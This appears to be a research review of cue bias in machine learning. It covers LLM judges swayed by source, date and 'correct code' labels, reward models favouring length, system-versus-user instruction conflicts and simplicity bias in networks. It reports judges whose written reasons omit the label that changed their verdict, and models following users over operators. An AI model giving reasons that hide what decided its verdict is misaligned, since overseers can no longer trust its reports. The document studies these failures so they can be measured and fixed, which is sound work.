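GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 answer in 62% of pairs when that answer was labeled as an expert's and the other as coming from an unknown source. When the labels were swapped, it chose the first answer in 44%, so the VSR is 18 percentage points. Marioriyad and colleagues define the VSR as the share of verdicts that flip, but their figures give the net change, the share of pairs where the verdict follows the label minus the share where it goes against it. The flip rate is therefore at least 18%.

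| Preference (VSR in percentage points) | GPT-4o, ELI5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, ELI5 | GPT-4o, LitBench | Gemini 2.5 Flash, LitBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert over unknown source | 18 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Human over unknown source | 7 | 3 | 14 | 6 |
| Human over language model | 4 | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| Language model over unknown source | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| New over old | 30 | 16 | 16 | 4 |

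Marioriyad and colleagues use this to rank the sources in the order expert, human, language model, unknown source. This ranking compares the values of one cue, the source label, and does not show how that cue ranks against content.

The evidence for the top of the order is thin. The researchers never compared "expert" with "human" directly. They ranked "expert" higher because it led "unknown source" by 18 points, while "human" led it by 7. This kind of indirect comparison gives the wrong answer elsewhere in the table. In three of the four columns, "human" has a larger lead over "language model" than over "unknown source", which would put "unknown source" above "language model", but the direct comparison puts it below.

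*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Gender labels shifted verdicts by −6 to +4 points in no consistent direction, which gives a rough idea of how large a shift can be by chance. The lead of "language model" over "unknown source" is no larger, although it had the same sign in every comparison. Date and education labels often have far larger effects. The table gives the VSR in percentage points and, after the slash, the percentage of written reasons that mention the label.

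| Judge | New over old, LitBench | Educated over uneducated author, ELI5 | Educated over uneducated author, LitBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 / 0 | 14 / 2.5 | 8 / 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 / 1 | 14 / 3.5 | 19 / 3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 / 0 | 36 / 58 | 35 / 6.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 / 5 | 51 / 76 | 74 / 13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 / 0 | 32 / 3 | 65 / 1.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 / 0 | 36 / 7 | 46 / 5.5 |

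A judge that ranked a label strictly above content would have a VSR of 100. Qwen3 and Claude 3 Haiku came closest. When they judged stories, a label about education or date decided at least seven in ten of their verdicts. The label changed a minority of GPT-4o's verdicts. This is consistent with a weighted sum of label and content, in which the label changes the verdict only when the two texts are close in quality, but neither study measured how close the pairs were.

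### Reasons that leave out the label

The *cue acknowledgment rate* (CAR) is the share of written reasons that explicitly mention the label. In the 2025 study, it was zero for both judges under every set of labels.

A reason should mention the label only when the label changed the verdict. The date labels changed GPT-4o's verdict on at least 30 of the 100 ELI5 pairs. In each of those pairs, one of the two verdicts must differ from the verdict without labels. So at least 30 of the 200 reasons (15%) should have mentioned the date, but none did.

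The output format helps explain this. The model writes its verdict before its reason, so the reason can't have influenced the verdict. The prompt also asks why the chosen answer is better. Nearly any answer has some clarity or detail to praise, so the model can justify either verdict without mentioning the label.

Two judges did mention the date often on ELI5. It appeared in 46% of Gemma 3's reasons and 57% of Qwen3's, while their verdicts shifted by 37 and 32 points. On stories, the mentions fell to 0% and 5%, but the verdicts still shifted by about 30 points. The mentions may have fallen because being up to date is a more presentable reason for preferring an explanation than for preferring a story. Mentioning a label also doesn't prove that it had an effect, since Qwen3 mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its ELI5 reasons but its verdicts shifted by only 3 points.

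Telling a judge which criteria to consider does not necessarily reduce its bias. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave five small models pairs of summaries with the same content, one padded with redundant text. The padding moved 4% to 11% of verdicts towards the longer summary. When the prompt told the judges to assess accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, the padding moved 9% to 14% of them, although the output format still put the verdict before the explanation.

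A stricter procedure reduced the shift to at most 2%. The judge wrote notes with quotations, which it could not change later, and had to score the summaries from those notes alone. Judges also declared far more ties, which was correct for summaries with equal content but could hide small real differences. Tapwal and colleagues give no error margins.

### When a label is fair evidence

A source label can be real evidence of quality. Suppose two explanations contradict each other on a fact the judge can't check, and exactly one is right. If experts are right about such facts 90% of the time and unknown sources 70%, the chance that the expert is the one who is right is

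(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) ≈ 79%

A judge that preferred the expert would be reasoning well. If it could check the fact itself, the label should no longer matter.

Giving weight to a source label is a mistake when the content already settles the question or when the purpose is to compare the sources. If a judge favours text labelled as human, a developer can learn little from it about whether a new model writes better than people. Giving labels any weight also encourages cheating when contestants can write their own.

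In both studies by Marioriyad and colleagues, it may have been reasonable for the judges to use the labels. They weren't told that the labels were arbitrary, and a user who adds a sentence about the author presumably thinks it is relevant. Neither study rules out this explanation, because neither checks the verdicts against a known right answer. *Belief in Authority* (2026) criticises artificially inserted labels of this kind as unrealistic.

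The effect of date labels can be partly explained as a reasonable use of the date as evidence of quality. Five of the six judges in the 2026 study gave these labels more weight on ELI5, where facts can go out of date, than on stories. But Claude 3 Haiku's 71-point shift on stories is hard to justify, since the judge had the text of each story and a story doesn't get worse with age.

Computer code allows a better test, because running it shows whether it is correct. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) took one correct and one incorrect solution to each of 200 programming problems in each of five languages and added a comment at the top. The judges had to reason before giving a verdict. The table shows the percentage of correct Python programs accepted and, after the slash, the percentage of incorrect ones rejected.

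| Comment | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7 / 63.1 | 64.2 / 80.7 | 49.0 / 83.5 |
| An expert wrote this | 84.6 / 60.8 | 63.2 / 81.3 | 46.2 / 83.5 |
| A beginner wrote this | 79.6 / 71.0 | 53.2 / 86.8 | 49.5 / 84.9 |
| "Correct code" | 92.2 / 51.0 | 82.8 / 65.3 | 83.3 / 58.1 |

The comment "correct code" made all three judges accept more programs, both correct and incorrect. Accuracy averaged over both kinds of program fell slightly for GPT-4o and rose for the other two judges, which had been too strict, so the effect would not be visible from average accuracy alone.

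The judges were often wrong about the code, so it would be reasonable for them to rely somewhat on outside evidence. But the comment with the largest effect is one that anyone can add to any program, and it gives almost no evidence about whether the program works. The expert comment, which would be better evidence if true, had almost no effect. The judges therefore didn't weigh the comments by their value as evidence, which counts against the innocent explanation that they were making reasonable use of outside evidence. The result also shows that a strong preference for experts on ELI5 does not carry over to every task.

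### Tests on newer models

The judges in these experiments are old by 2026 standards. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. To keep writing style out of the comparison, the researchers had each model choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. The judges then scored these selections from 1 to 7.

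For each judge, the researchers paired its own selections with other models' selections that it had scored almost equally without labels. They described each selection to the judge as "your own selection" or as the work of another language model. Selections labeled as the judge's own averaged 4.92 or 4.91, depending on who had actually made them, and those labeled as another model's averaged 4.50 or 4.48. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labeled as their own.

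Here, too, the label could be evidence, because a judge's own selections might suit its standards. Without labels, most of the judges scored their own selections higher than those of other models. But Grok 4.3, also without labels, gave its own selections an average of 3.68 and those of other models 4.35, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B showed a similar gap. If the label served as evidence for these two judges, "your own selection" should have lowered their scores, but it raised them.

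Other tasks show weaker effects. In *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026), changing authority, framing or demographic details flipped an average of 1.3% of decisions in fields such as hiring and finance for Claude Opus 4.6, 3.7% for GPT-5.2 and 4.0% for Gemini 3 Flash. Across all 11 models tested, changes in authority flipped 5.8% of decisions overall but 22.6% in finance. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), source labels hardly affected language models' judgments of logical fallacies, because a fallacy is visible in the text and a label adds less information. The labels affected people's judgments more.

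None of these experiments repeats the comparison of expert, human, language model and unknown source, so that order is known only from older judges.

### Reward models that favour length and format

A *reward model* is a judge that returns a numerical score instead of a verdict. Developers use it to train chatbots by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. If the reward model gives extra points for length, the chatbot learns to write longer answers. The score comes without a written reason, so a tester has to change the answers to find such a shortcut.

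Reward models learn from pairs of answers in which people have marked one as better. For a question x with preferred answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻, the model R has the margin

m = R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻)

The Bradley–Terry method trains the model by minimising −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)) and m is the margin between the preferred answer's score and the other answer's score. The loss falls as m grows. If people's preferred answers also tend to be longer or better formatted, the model can increase m by giving higher scores for length or formatting.

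In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) look for the pairs that encourage this and give them less weight. Before training, a program makes several edited versions of each preferred answer. It removes headings, bullet points and bold type, deletes repetition and filler, and replaces confident or flattering phrases with neutral ones. It also shortens preferred answers that are much longer than the rejected ones. In maths and code, it leaves equations and program logic unchanged.

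A filter then discards versions that are empty, unchanged or too different. A version must share at least 55% of its tokens (words or parts of words) with the original, or 75% for code and 85% for maths. Maths and code versions must also keep every number. These checks are crude, since a version that lost the word "not" could pass.

During training, the current reward model scores the remaining versions. If m_cf is the margin of an edited version over the rejected answer, the pair's sensitivity s and weight w are

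s = average of |m − m_cf| + μ · (share of versions with m_cf < 0)

w = max(0.1, 1 − s)

where μ sets the penalty for versions that lose to the rejected answer. Suppose the original margin is 0.8 and two edited versions have margins of 0.6 and −0.1. The margin changes by 0.2 and 0.9, or 0.55 on average, and half of the versions lose. If μ is 0.2, s is 0.65 and w is 0.35, so the pair counts about a third as much as one whose margin doesn't move. A pair without valid edits keeps its full weight.

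Liu and colleagues trained two sizes of the open model Qwen3 and tested them on RM-Bench, where the model has to score the better of two answers higher. The table gives accuracy in per cent. In the hard pairs, superficial cues are poor indicators of quality.

| Model and training | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary | 91.3 | 74.4 | 41.3 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1 | 78.2 | 50.0 | 73.1 |
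| Qwen3-8B, ordinary | 90.3 | 76.6 | 49.8 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 90.4 | 78.0 | 54.4 | 74.2 |

Guessing would give 50%, so after ordinary training something was biasing the smaller model towards the worse answer in hard pairs. DynaCF removed this bias, but the model still did no better than chance on them. On another test, RewardBench 2, the larger model improved only from 67.9% to 68.0%. Liu and colleagues report no repeated runs, so the smaller gains may be due to chance.

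When the researchers calculated the weights once, before training, the smaller model's overall score fell to 66.4%, below its score with ordinary training. An untrained reward model has not yet learned the shortcuts, so its sensitivities give little information about which pairs will encourage them. Using the edited answers as extra training examples also lowered the score slightly, whereas adding view-flipped X-rays to the training data had greatly reduced reliance on the view.

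The formula may also reduce the weight of pairs for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. It penalises any change in the margin, including an increase when the program removes padding. It counts every edited version that loses to the rejected answer, even if the original answer was already losing, so pairs that the model currently gets wrong lose weight whether or not length or format caused the error. Some of these pairs may be mislabelled, and giving those less weight could improve the scores by itself. A comparison with weights based only on the original margin would show how much of the gain comes from the edited answers.

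## Conflicting instructions: type of request over source of request

A fixed ordering of cues, which was the fault in the cases so far, is the goal when a chatbot receives conflicting instructions. A chatbot receives a series of messages, each with a role. The *system message* comes from the operator, the company or developer that runs the chatbot, and the *user message* comes from the person talking to it. When the two conflict, the chatbot is meant to follow the system message, whichever of the two demands it contains.

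Operators want this order so that their product behaves as they designed it. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a maths tutor that the operator has told to help without giving away the answer. A pupil asks for just the answer, and if the model gives it, the product is no longer working as a tutor. OpenAI trains its models on a longer ranking, with system messages first, then developer messages, then user messages, then the output of tools such as a web search.

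### One pair of demands, exchanged

Geng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Control Illusion*, a study first posted in 2025, tested this order with harmless demands that no answer can meet together. They took 100 everyday tasks, such as writing a blog post about a trip to Japan, and six pairs of demands:

- English or French
- all capitals or all lowercase
- at least 300 words or fewer than 50
- at least 10 sentences or fewer than 5
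- include or avoid the words "awesome" and "need"
- use "like" at least five times or fewer than twice

The researchers put one demand in the system message and the other in the user message, after the task. They then swapped the two demands, which gave 100 × 6 × 2 = 1,200 prompts, and checked the answers with a program.

The exchange separates obedience to a role from a liking for a demand. With the language pair, four simple rules give these results:

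| The model's rule | System asks for English, user for French | System asks for French, user for English | System obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the system | English | French | 100% |
| Follow the user | French | English | 0% |
| Prefer English | English | English | 50% |
| Prefer French | French | French | 50% |

A tester who ran only the first arrangement would confuse a model that prefers English with one that obeys the system.

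The main measure, R1, is the share of answers that follow only the system instruction. R2 is the share that follow only the user's instruction. The remaining answers, such as a text in both languages, follow neither. The table shows R1 as a percentage for short prompts, next to how often each model followed a single instruction when no other conflicted with it. In the "emphasised" layout, the system message adds "You must always follow this constraint". The last column averages over three layouts, each with short prompts and with longer, more realistic ones.

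| Model | One demand alone | Plain conflict | Emphasised | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4 | 10.1 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3 | 6.8 | 10.8 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.9 | 14.2 | 31.7 | 16.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2 | 20.3 | 32.6 | 29.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4 | 42.7 | 49.4 | 45.8 |
| GPT-4o | 90.8 | 47.0 | 63.8 | 40.8 |

The models could meet the demands but mostly did not prioritize the system's over the user's. They also rarely mentioned the conflict. Qwen did so in 0.1% of answers, and the larger Llama had the highest rate, at 20.3%. When GPT-4o mentioned the conflict, it almost never followed the user's demand, but about half of those answers met neither demand.

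A second measure, the priority adherence ratio, leaves out answers that meet neither demand:

PAR = R1 / (R1 + R2)

A model that chose between demands only by their type, regardless of source, would score about 50%. GPT-4o mini scored 47.5%, Claude 23.6% and Qwen 14.4%. The source of a demand therefore had a large effect on Claude and Qwen, but in the wrong direction, because they favoured the user's demand. That demand also came last, so its position may have contributed.

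### Demands that won in either place

To measure the liking for a demand by itself, Geng and colleagues put both demands in the user message, in both orders. If R_c1 and R_c2 are the shares of answers that meet each demand, the constraint bias is

CB = (R_c1 − R_c2) / (R_c1 + R_c2)

If 75 of 100 answers are in lowercase, 15 in capitals and 10 in neither, the bias towards lowercase is (75 − 15)/(75 + 15), or 0.67. Biases above 0.5 were common. All six models favoured lowercase over capitals, more sentences over fewer, and avoiding the keywords over including them. Other preferences differed between models. Qwen strongly favoured answers under 50 words, while the smaller Llama favoured answers of more than 300 words.

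Geng and colleagues suggest that the shared biases come from the training text, most of which is in lowercase. Some of these biases may reflect default behaviour rather than how models resolve conflicting instructions. A blog post normally has more than ten sentences, so a model that ignored both instructions would still seem to favour the longer version. A run with neither instruction in the prompt would measure this effect.

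Some failures don't come from a bias toward one request. Geng and colleagues cite Qwen's answers to the language pair as an example of such a bias, but they also report that Qwen always followed the user there. Qwen therefore switched language whenever the user did, which means it was following the source of the request.

In the 2025 version of the study, Geng and colleagues also tried two remedies. Numbering the demands and stating which number had priority brought a clear improvement, though the models often still followed the demand they usually followed. Fine-tuning the smaller Llama on four of the pairs gave uneven gains on the other two.

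### The chief executive and the intern

The models might respond better to forms of authority that are common in ordinary text. Geng and colleagues put both demands in the user message and attributed them to a CEO and an intern, to the journal *Nature* and a personal blog, or to a majority and a minority of experts. They varied the order of the demands and which one had the stronger backing. The table shows the PAR, which is how often the higher-ranking source won, in per cent.

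| Model | System over user | CEO over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.4 | 54.0 | 57.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6 | 32.4 | 36.8 | 62.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5 | 70.0 | 73.2 | 77.8 |

Geng and colleagues conclude that social cues influence the models more than roles do. Every social figure is higher than the figure for roles in the same row, but the figures should be compared with 50%. Claude's 32.4% means that it followed the intern about twice as often as the CEO. Qwen's answers were further from 50% in the test of roles than in any social test, though below 50% rather than above it. The conclusion holds best for GPT-4o mini, and for the majority view, which all three models followed more often than not. As with the source labels that swayed judges, a few words about who is speaking can change the outcome, but not always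 in favour of the higher rank.

### Inside the model

A model that ignores the system message may still represent the conflict internally. *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) examined the activity inside Llama 3.1 8B on 120,000 prompts of this kind. A simple classifier applied to this activity just before the answer began could predict which demand would win, with an AUC above 0.89. The classifiers for conflicts between system and user relied on different patterns of activity from those for the three social conflicts, so the model does not seem to represent the system message as another authority figure.

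Zeng also measured how much the words of each demand pushed the model towards its first output word. The two demands pushed in opposite directions in 25.6% of conflicts between system and user and in 16.4% of those between majority and minority. (The workshop abstract of *Who is In Charge?* gives 17% instead of 25.6%.) The system's demand had more influence than the user's in only 6.5% of prompts, while the majority's had more than the minority's in 71%. Zeng takes this to mean that the model detects the conflict with the system message but has no stable rule for resolving it.

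Some demands nearly always win, so a classifier could predict the winner just by recognising the demands. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, checked for this in the same model with 41 pairs of demands, using equal numbers of answers that followed the system and the user. A classifier given only the pair, its arrangement and the style of wording was right 80% of the time, while one given the model's activity was right 97% of the time. The type and wording of a request therefore predict much of the outcome, but the model's activity contains additional information about it.

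They then changed that activity while the model was writing. Adding a direction averaged from four pairs of demands raised the share of intelligible answers that followed the system instruction from 13% to 53%. Adding the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised it only to 16%, so a pattern that predicts which instruction wins does not necessarily control the outcome. Even with the averaged direction, the model did not always follow the system instruction. In one case the system instruction was to use the present tense and the user's was to use the past, but the altered model wrote in the future tense, which the checking program accepted as present.

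Zeng's own attempt again shows why it matters to swap the instructions between messages. The prompt asked for the capital of China, with one message asking for fewer than five words and the other for more than 30. Adding a direction taken from the social conflicts shortened the answer whether the system message asked for a short answer or a long one, so the first case alone would have looked like obedience to the system message.

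### First in a message, last in a conversation

The order of demands matters even when they don't conflict. Zeng, He and colleagues' *Order Matters* (2025) found that models followed a list of compatible demands better when the hard ones came before the easy ones.

In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) kept the text of each demand fixed and changed only how it reached the model, to separate the effects of position and role. They tested 14 open models, most with step-by-step reasoning both on and off. A typical conflict is over whether to write names in a data file like "userName" or like "user_name". In the main experiment, each demand came from every source equally often, so any preference a model had for particular demands cancels out.

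When two conflicting demands were in the same message, the models followed the first rather than the second 72% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. When the demands were in separate messages, the models followed the first only 23% to 63% of the time. A fixed preference for the earlier or later demand can't describe both results. The next table covers separate messages and gives the range across models, as a percentage of the replies that followed one of the demands. Its middle column excludes the operator and compares user messages, tool results and saved notes in both orders.

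| Model family | Later message wins, no operator involved | Operator's demand wins when it comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 69–89 | 6–17 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 60–81 | 12–42 |
| gpt-oss | 51–58 | 63–76 |

In Qwen 3, an early message from any other source won 11% to 31% of the time, so the operator's demand did even worse than its position would suggest. Laddha and colleagues also sent the same words as a user message labeled "operator policy". When the task was to call a tool or write a file, the real system message won 6 to 49 percentage points less often than this imitation in every model. The role itself may not be the cause, because these models' system message also contains their tool descriptions, next to the operator's demand. The drop did not appear in formatting tasks, which have no tools.

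Message boundaries may also help explain a result from Balp-Straffon and colleagues. Both of their Llama models obeyed the system message 26 to 29 points less often than they followed the first demand when both demands were in the user message. This gap could reflect an aversion to the system role, but it could also come from splitting the demands across two messages. In the models that Laddha and colleagues tested, splitting them was enough to reduce compliance with the first demand by 20 to 61 points.

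### Models trained on the order

The failure has shrunk in models whose developers train them to rank instructions by source, but it persists in many others. OpenAI trained the two gpt-oss models to rank system above developer above user, and they are the only models in the last table that usually follow the operator. The result is weaker when replies that took no action are counted, with the larger model following the operator's demand 51% of the time and the smaller 35%.

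The eight models tested by Balp-Straffon and colleagues obeyed the system message between 10% and 96% of the time. Putting a demand in the system message instead of at the start of the user message raised its success rate by 45 points in Gemma-4-31B and 20 in gpt-oss-20b. It made almost no difference in Gemma-3-27B, whose input format has no system role and joins the two texts.

OpenAI's training examples are deliberately easy, such as an instruction to answer only "Yes" or "No" followed by a message that tries to get a different answer. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) point out in *IH-Challenge* that a model may fail a harder test because it can't carry out the instruction, not because it ranks the sources wrongly. By OpenAI's own figures, training raised GPT-5 Mini's score on an internal test of conflicts between system and user instructions from 0.84 to 0.95, but a measure of preference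 for the model's ordinary answers fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

Training can also use examples that swap the system's and user's requests. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) paired text-processing tasks that apply to each other. The system might ask the model to put the user's message inside tags, while the user asks it to swap capitals and small letters in the system message. Other examples reverse the roles, which also reverses the correct answer, so favoring one task doesn't help the model in training. They measured performance under conflict as a percentage of performance without it. Across four other benchmarks, this figure rose by 34 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19 for Gemma4-12B. Both models date from 2026, but they had struggled with these paired tasks before this training.

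Language also affects which instruction a model follows. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that, across 13 models, models followed the higher-ranking instruction better when the two instructions were in different languages.

Longer rankings remain hard for the leading models of early 2026. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the instructions within one message numbered priorities, with up to 12 levels. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 42.7% of the tasks, GPT-5.4 39.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 33.2%. These scores are not comparable with scores on a single pair of conflicting instructions, because a model passes a task only if it satisfies every winning instruction, and one half of the benchmark has about 13 of these per task.

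In a more revealing test, Zhang and colleagues shifted the priority numbers in the prompts by up to three without changing their order, so the correct answer stayed the same. In five of six models, 8% to 17% of the coding tasks changed from pass to fail or from fail to pass. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since a model can answer the same prompt differently twice. GPT-5.4 passed 15.5% of the coding tasks without reasoning and 60.9% at the high reasoning setting.

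## Why one cue outranks another

In the card-sorting experiment, networks relied on colour even though scale, shape and orientation predicted the label just as well, so something other than predictivity must have determined the order. Researchers have proposed that networks favour the simplest cue, the one that is easiest to extract, or the one that was reliable early in training. These proposals overlap, because simple cues are often easy to extract, but each implies a different way to change the order.

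### More ways to follow colour

Scimeca and colleagues explain the order by how common each kind of solution is. Many settings of a network's weights fit the diagonal images perfectly. If far more of these settings make the network follow colour than orientation, training that starts from random weights will probably end at one that follows colour.

To obtain networks that follow cues they rarely choose on their own, researchers trained some on images with every combination of cues, labelled by the cue they wanted the network to follow. They then measured how small random changes to the weights affected the error on diagonal images, in which every cue predicts the label. The error rose slowly for a network that followed colour and steeply for one that followed orientation. The researchers also moved the weights some distance from each solution and retrained the network. Networks that had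 followed colour returned to it even from far away, while the others increasingly switched to colour as the distance grew. Finally, the researchers connected a colour solution to an orientation solution by a path along which every network fits the diagonal images. Networks on this path relied mainly on colour until close to the orientation end.

Colour solutions may be common because colour is simple. The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) of a function f is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Scimeca and colleagues define the complexity of a cue by the simplest function that reproduces its labels with an error below a small limit δ:

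K(cue) = min K(f), over all f with error below δ

Earlier theoretical work suggests that random weights produce a function f with a probability of at most about 2^(−a·K(f) + b), where K(f) is the complexity of f, and a and b are constants with a > 0. This upper limit falls exponentially as complexity increases.

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity (K), so the researchers counted the weights in the smallest version of ResNet20 that learned each cue's labels with under 1% error. Colour needed about 1,200 weights, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600. Orientation needed more than 273,000, since even the largest version they tried did not fully learn it. The networks preferred the cues in the same order, with colour first and orientation last.

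Four cues have only 24 possible orders, so a perfect match would occur by chance about 4% of the time. In the test that moved the weights, shape ranked ahead of scale, which doesn't match. The number of weights also depends on the kind of network, and a design that handled rotation well might make orientation easy to use. Training also follows the slope of the error from its starting point rather than picking weights at random, so even a common solution could be hard to reach.

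### A simple cue that beats more reliable ones

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a cue's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary between the classes. The simplest cue is a number that is positive for one class and negative for the other, so one cut separates them. In the complex cues, the classes alternate along the number line in five or seven stretches, so separating them takes four or six cuts.

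Each input combined one simple cue with 49 complex ones, and every cue predicted the label perfectly. To measure how much the networks relied on a cue, the researchers replaced its value in each test input with the value from another input chosen at random, which broke its link to the label. Randomising the simple cue reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Randomising all the complex cues had no effect on accuracy, even in a version with 249 of them. Yet networks trained without the simple cue learned the complex ones perfectly.

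Images gave the same result. Each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, either a 0 with a car or a 1 with a truck. Four convolutional networks classified the images by the digit and ignored the photograph, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when it had to classify by the photograph alone.

Shah and colleagues then made the simple cue match the label only 95% of the time, while the other 49 cues always matched it. Networks still relied on the simple cue alone and scored about 95% on new data. They scored 98% or more on the training data, so they had apparently memorised most of the exceptions instead of learning a reliable cue.

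This seems to conflict with the black-and-white images from 2019, where networks began to use the symbols once 23% of the patterns were wrong. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* offers a way to reconcile the two results. It treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels, whose expected length, apart from a constant, is

cost of a rule = L + N·D

Here L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D is the number of extra bits per example needed to correct the rule's errors. Suppose a colour rule has L = 100 and D = 0.5, while a shape rule has L = 1,100 and D = 0.1. The colour rule needs fewer bits in total up to 2,500 examples, and the shape rule needs fewer beyond that. If neither cue is ever wrong, D is 0 for both and the simpler rule needs fewer bits however large the training set is, as in the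 card-sorting experiment.

In an experiment with coloured digits, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. More data did not always help. When a complicated watermark predicted the label better than the digit did, networks relied on the digit, as intended, with small training sets but switched to the watermark with large enough ones.

In the data from Shah and colleagues, the simple cue was uninformative on 10% of the examples, so a reliable cue would save only about 0.1 bits per example. A network may therefore benefit from learning the complex cues only when it has several times as many examples as it would need to learn them if the simple cue were absent. If so, the networks' preference for the less reliable cue would disappear with enough data.

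This account's weakness is its measure of L. Researchers train a network on growing amounts of data in which only one cue is useful, and add up its excess errors until it has learned the rule. A rule therefore counts as simple if a network learns it from few examples, which is close to what the account is supposed to explain. The switching points still test the account, because they come from networks trained on all the cues together.

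Another limitation is that much of the evidence comes from artificial data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, attribute this to the lack of a general and rigorous definition of a feature, and supply one for networks with one hidden layer. Extreme reliance on the simplest cue is also not inevitable. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits the images that join digits to photographs and reports a method for producing networks that use the photographs. The method is based on what the paper calls spectral dynamics.

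### Strong signals against reliable ones

A cue can be simple and still be faint. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, built data in which they could change a cue's availability without changing its predictivity. Every example starts from two numbers, z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the intended cue. Each comes from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred at +μ for one class and −μ for the other. The sign of the number gives the right class 85% of the time if μ is 1.04, and 90% if μ is 1.28. A program then turns the two numbers into an input of 100 values:

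x = α_s·z_s·w_s + α_c·z_c·w_c

Each w is a fixed random direction, and each α sets how strongly its cue appears in the input. Changing μ affects a cue's predictivity, while changing α affects only its availability, since a classifier could divide by α without losing information.

Even the best possible classifier would make some use of the shortcut, because both cues carry information. At 85% and 90%, with the correlation between the cues that the researchers chose, it would give the intended cue about 2.5 times the shortcut's weight. They therefore compare each network with the best classifier on 900 test points that cover all combinations of the two cues evenly:

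reliance = (2/n)·(|Σ ŷ·sign(z_s)| − |Σ ŷ·sign(z_c)|)

bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the best classifier

Here n is the number of test points and ŷ is the network's answer, which must be coded as 1 or 0 for the stated range to be correct. Reliance is 1 for a network that follows only the shortcut and −1 for one that follows only the intended cue.

When both cues were right 90% of the time, networks relied more on the stronger one. They could also rely more on a less predictive cue if it was strong enough. For example, a shortcut that was right 85% of the time produced a bias when it was 64 times as strong as the intended cue. Deeper networks had a larger bias, while networks with linear units had little.

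The same happened in images where the colour of a circle and the colour of a square both predicted the class. A ResNet-18 relied more on the larger object, even when that object's colour was less predictive. In Waterbirds, a set of photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds, networks relied on the background more than its predictivity justified. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or removing the background's colour improved accuracy when the background was misleading.

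*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) finds a similar preference in images where texture matters most. Networks relied on a few coarse patterns, although the many fine ones predicted the label better.

### What the kernel analysis shows

Hermann and colleagues also studied the question mathematically, using the *neural tangent kernel*, a function that describes how much a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. In an extremely wide network, the kernel stays nearly constant during training, so mathematicians can work out what the network will learn.

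They asked how sensitive the learned function is to the strength of each cue. In a linear network, the two sensitivities are always equal. In a network with ReLU units, the function is more sensitive to cue 1 than to cue 2 when

a₁·μ₁ > a₂·μ₂

where a is the cue's strength and μ is its distance from zero, as above. With μ at 1.04 for the shortcut and 1.28 for the intended cue, the shortcut wins as soon as it is 1.24 times as strong. The difference first appears in the ninth derivative, however, so the theorem gives the direction of the preference and says little about its size.

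The proof also assumes that the examples of each class lie very close together. Under this assumption, both cues are almost never wrong, so μ measures how far apart the classes are more than how reliable a cue is. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, call the assumption "somewhat risky" because real data are scattered. They find that when it is dropped, linear networks also favour a cue shared by most of the training examples.

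They split the data into clusters and calculate the weight that a trained linear network gives to each. If the clusters lie in perpendicular directions and have the same variance σ², the size of the weight is

w = π·m / (σ² + π·m²)

where π is the cluster's share of the examples and m is its distance from zero. Suppose m is 1 and the shares are 95% and 5%. With σ² = 1, the weights are 0.49 and 0.05, so the common cluster counts ten times as much. With σ² = 0.001, they are 1.00 and 0.98, and the preference almost disappears.

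The two results contradict each other less than they seem to. Hermann and colleagues vary the strength of a cue and subtract what the best classifier would do from what the network does. Lim and colleagues vary how many examples share a cue and calculate the best linear fit. Some of the preference Lim and colleagues describe would therefore not count as bias in the earlier study.

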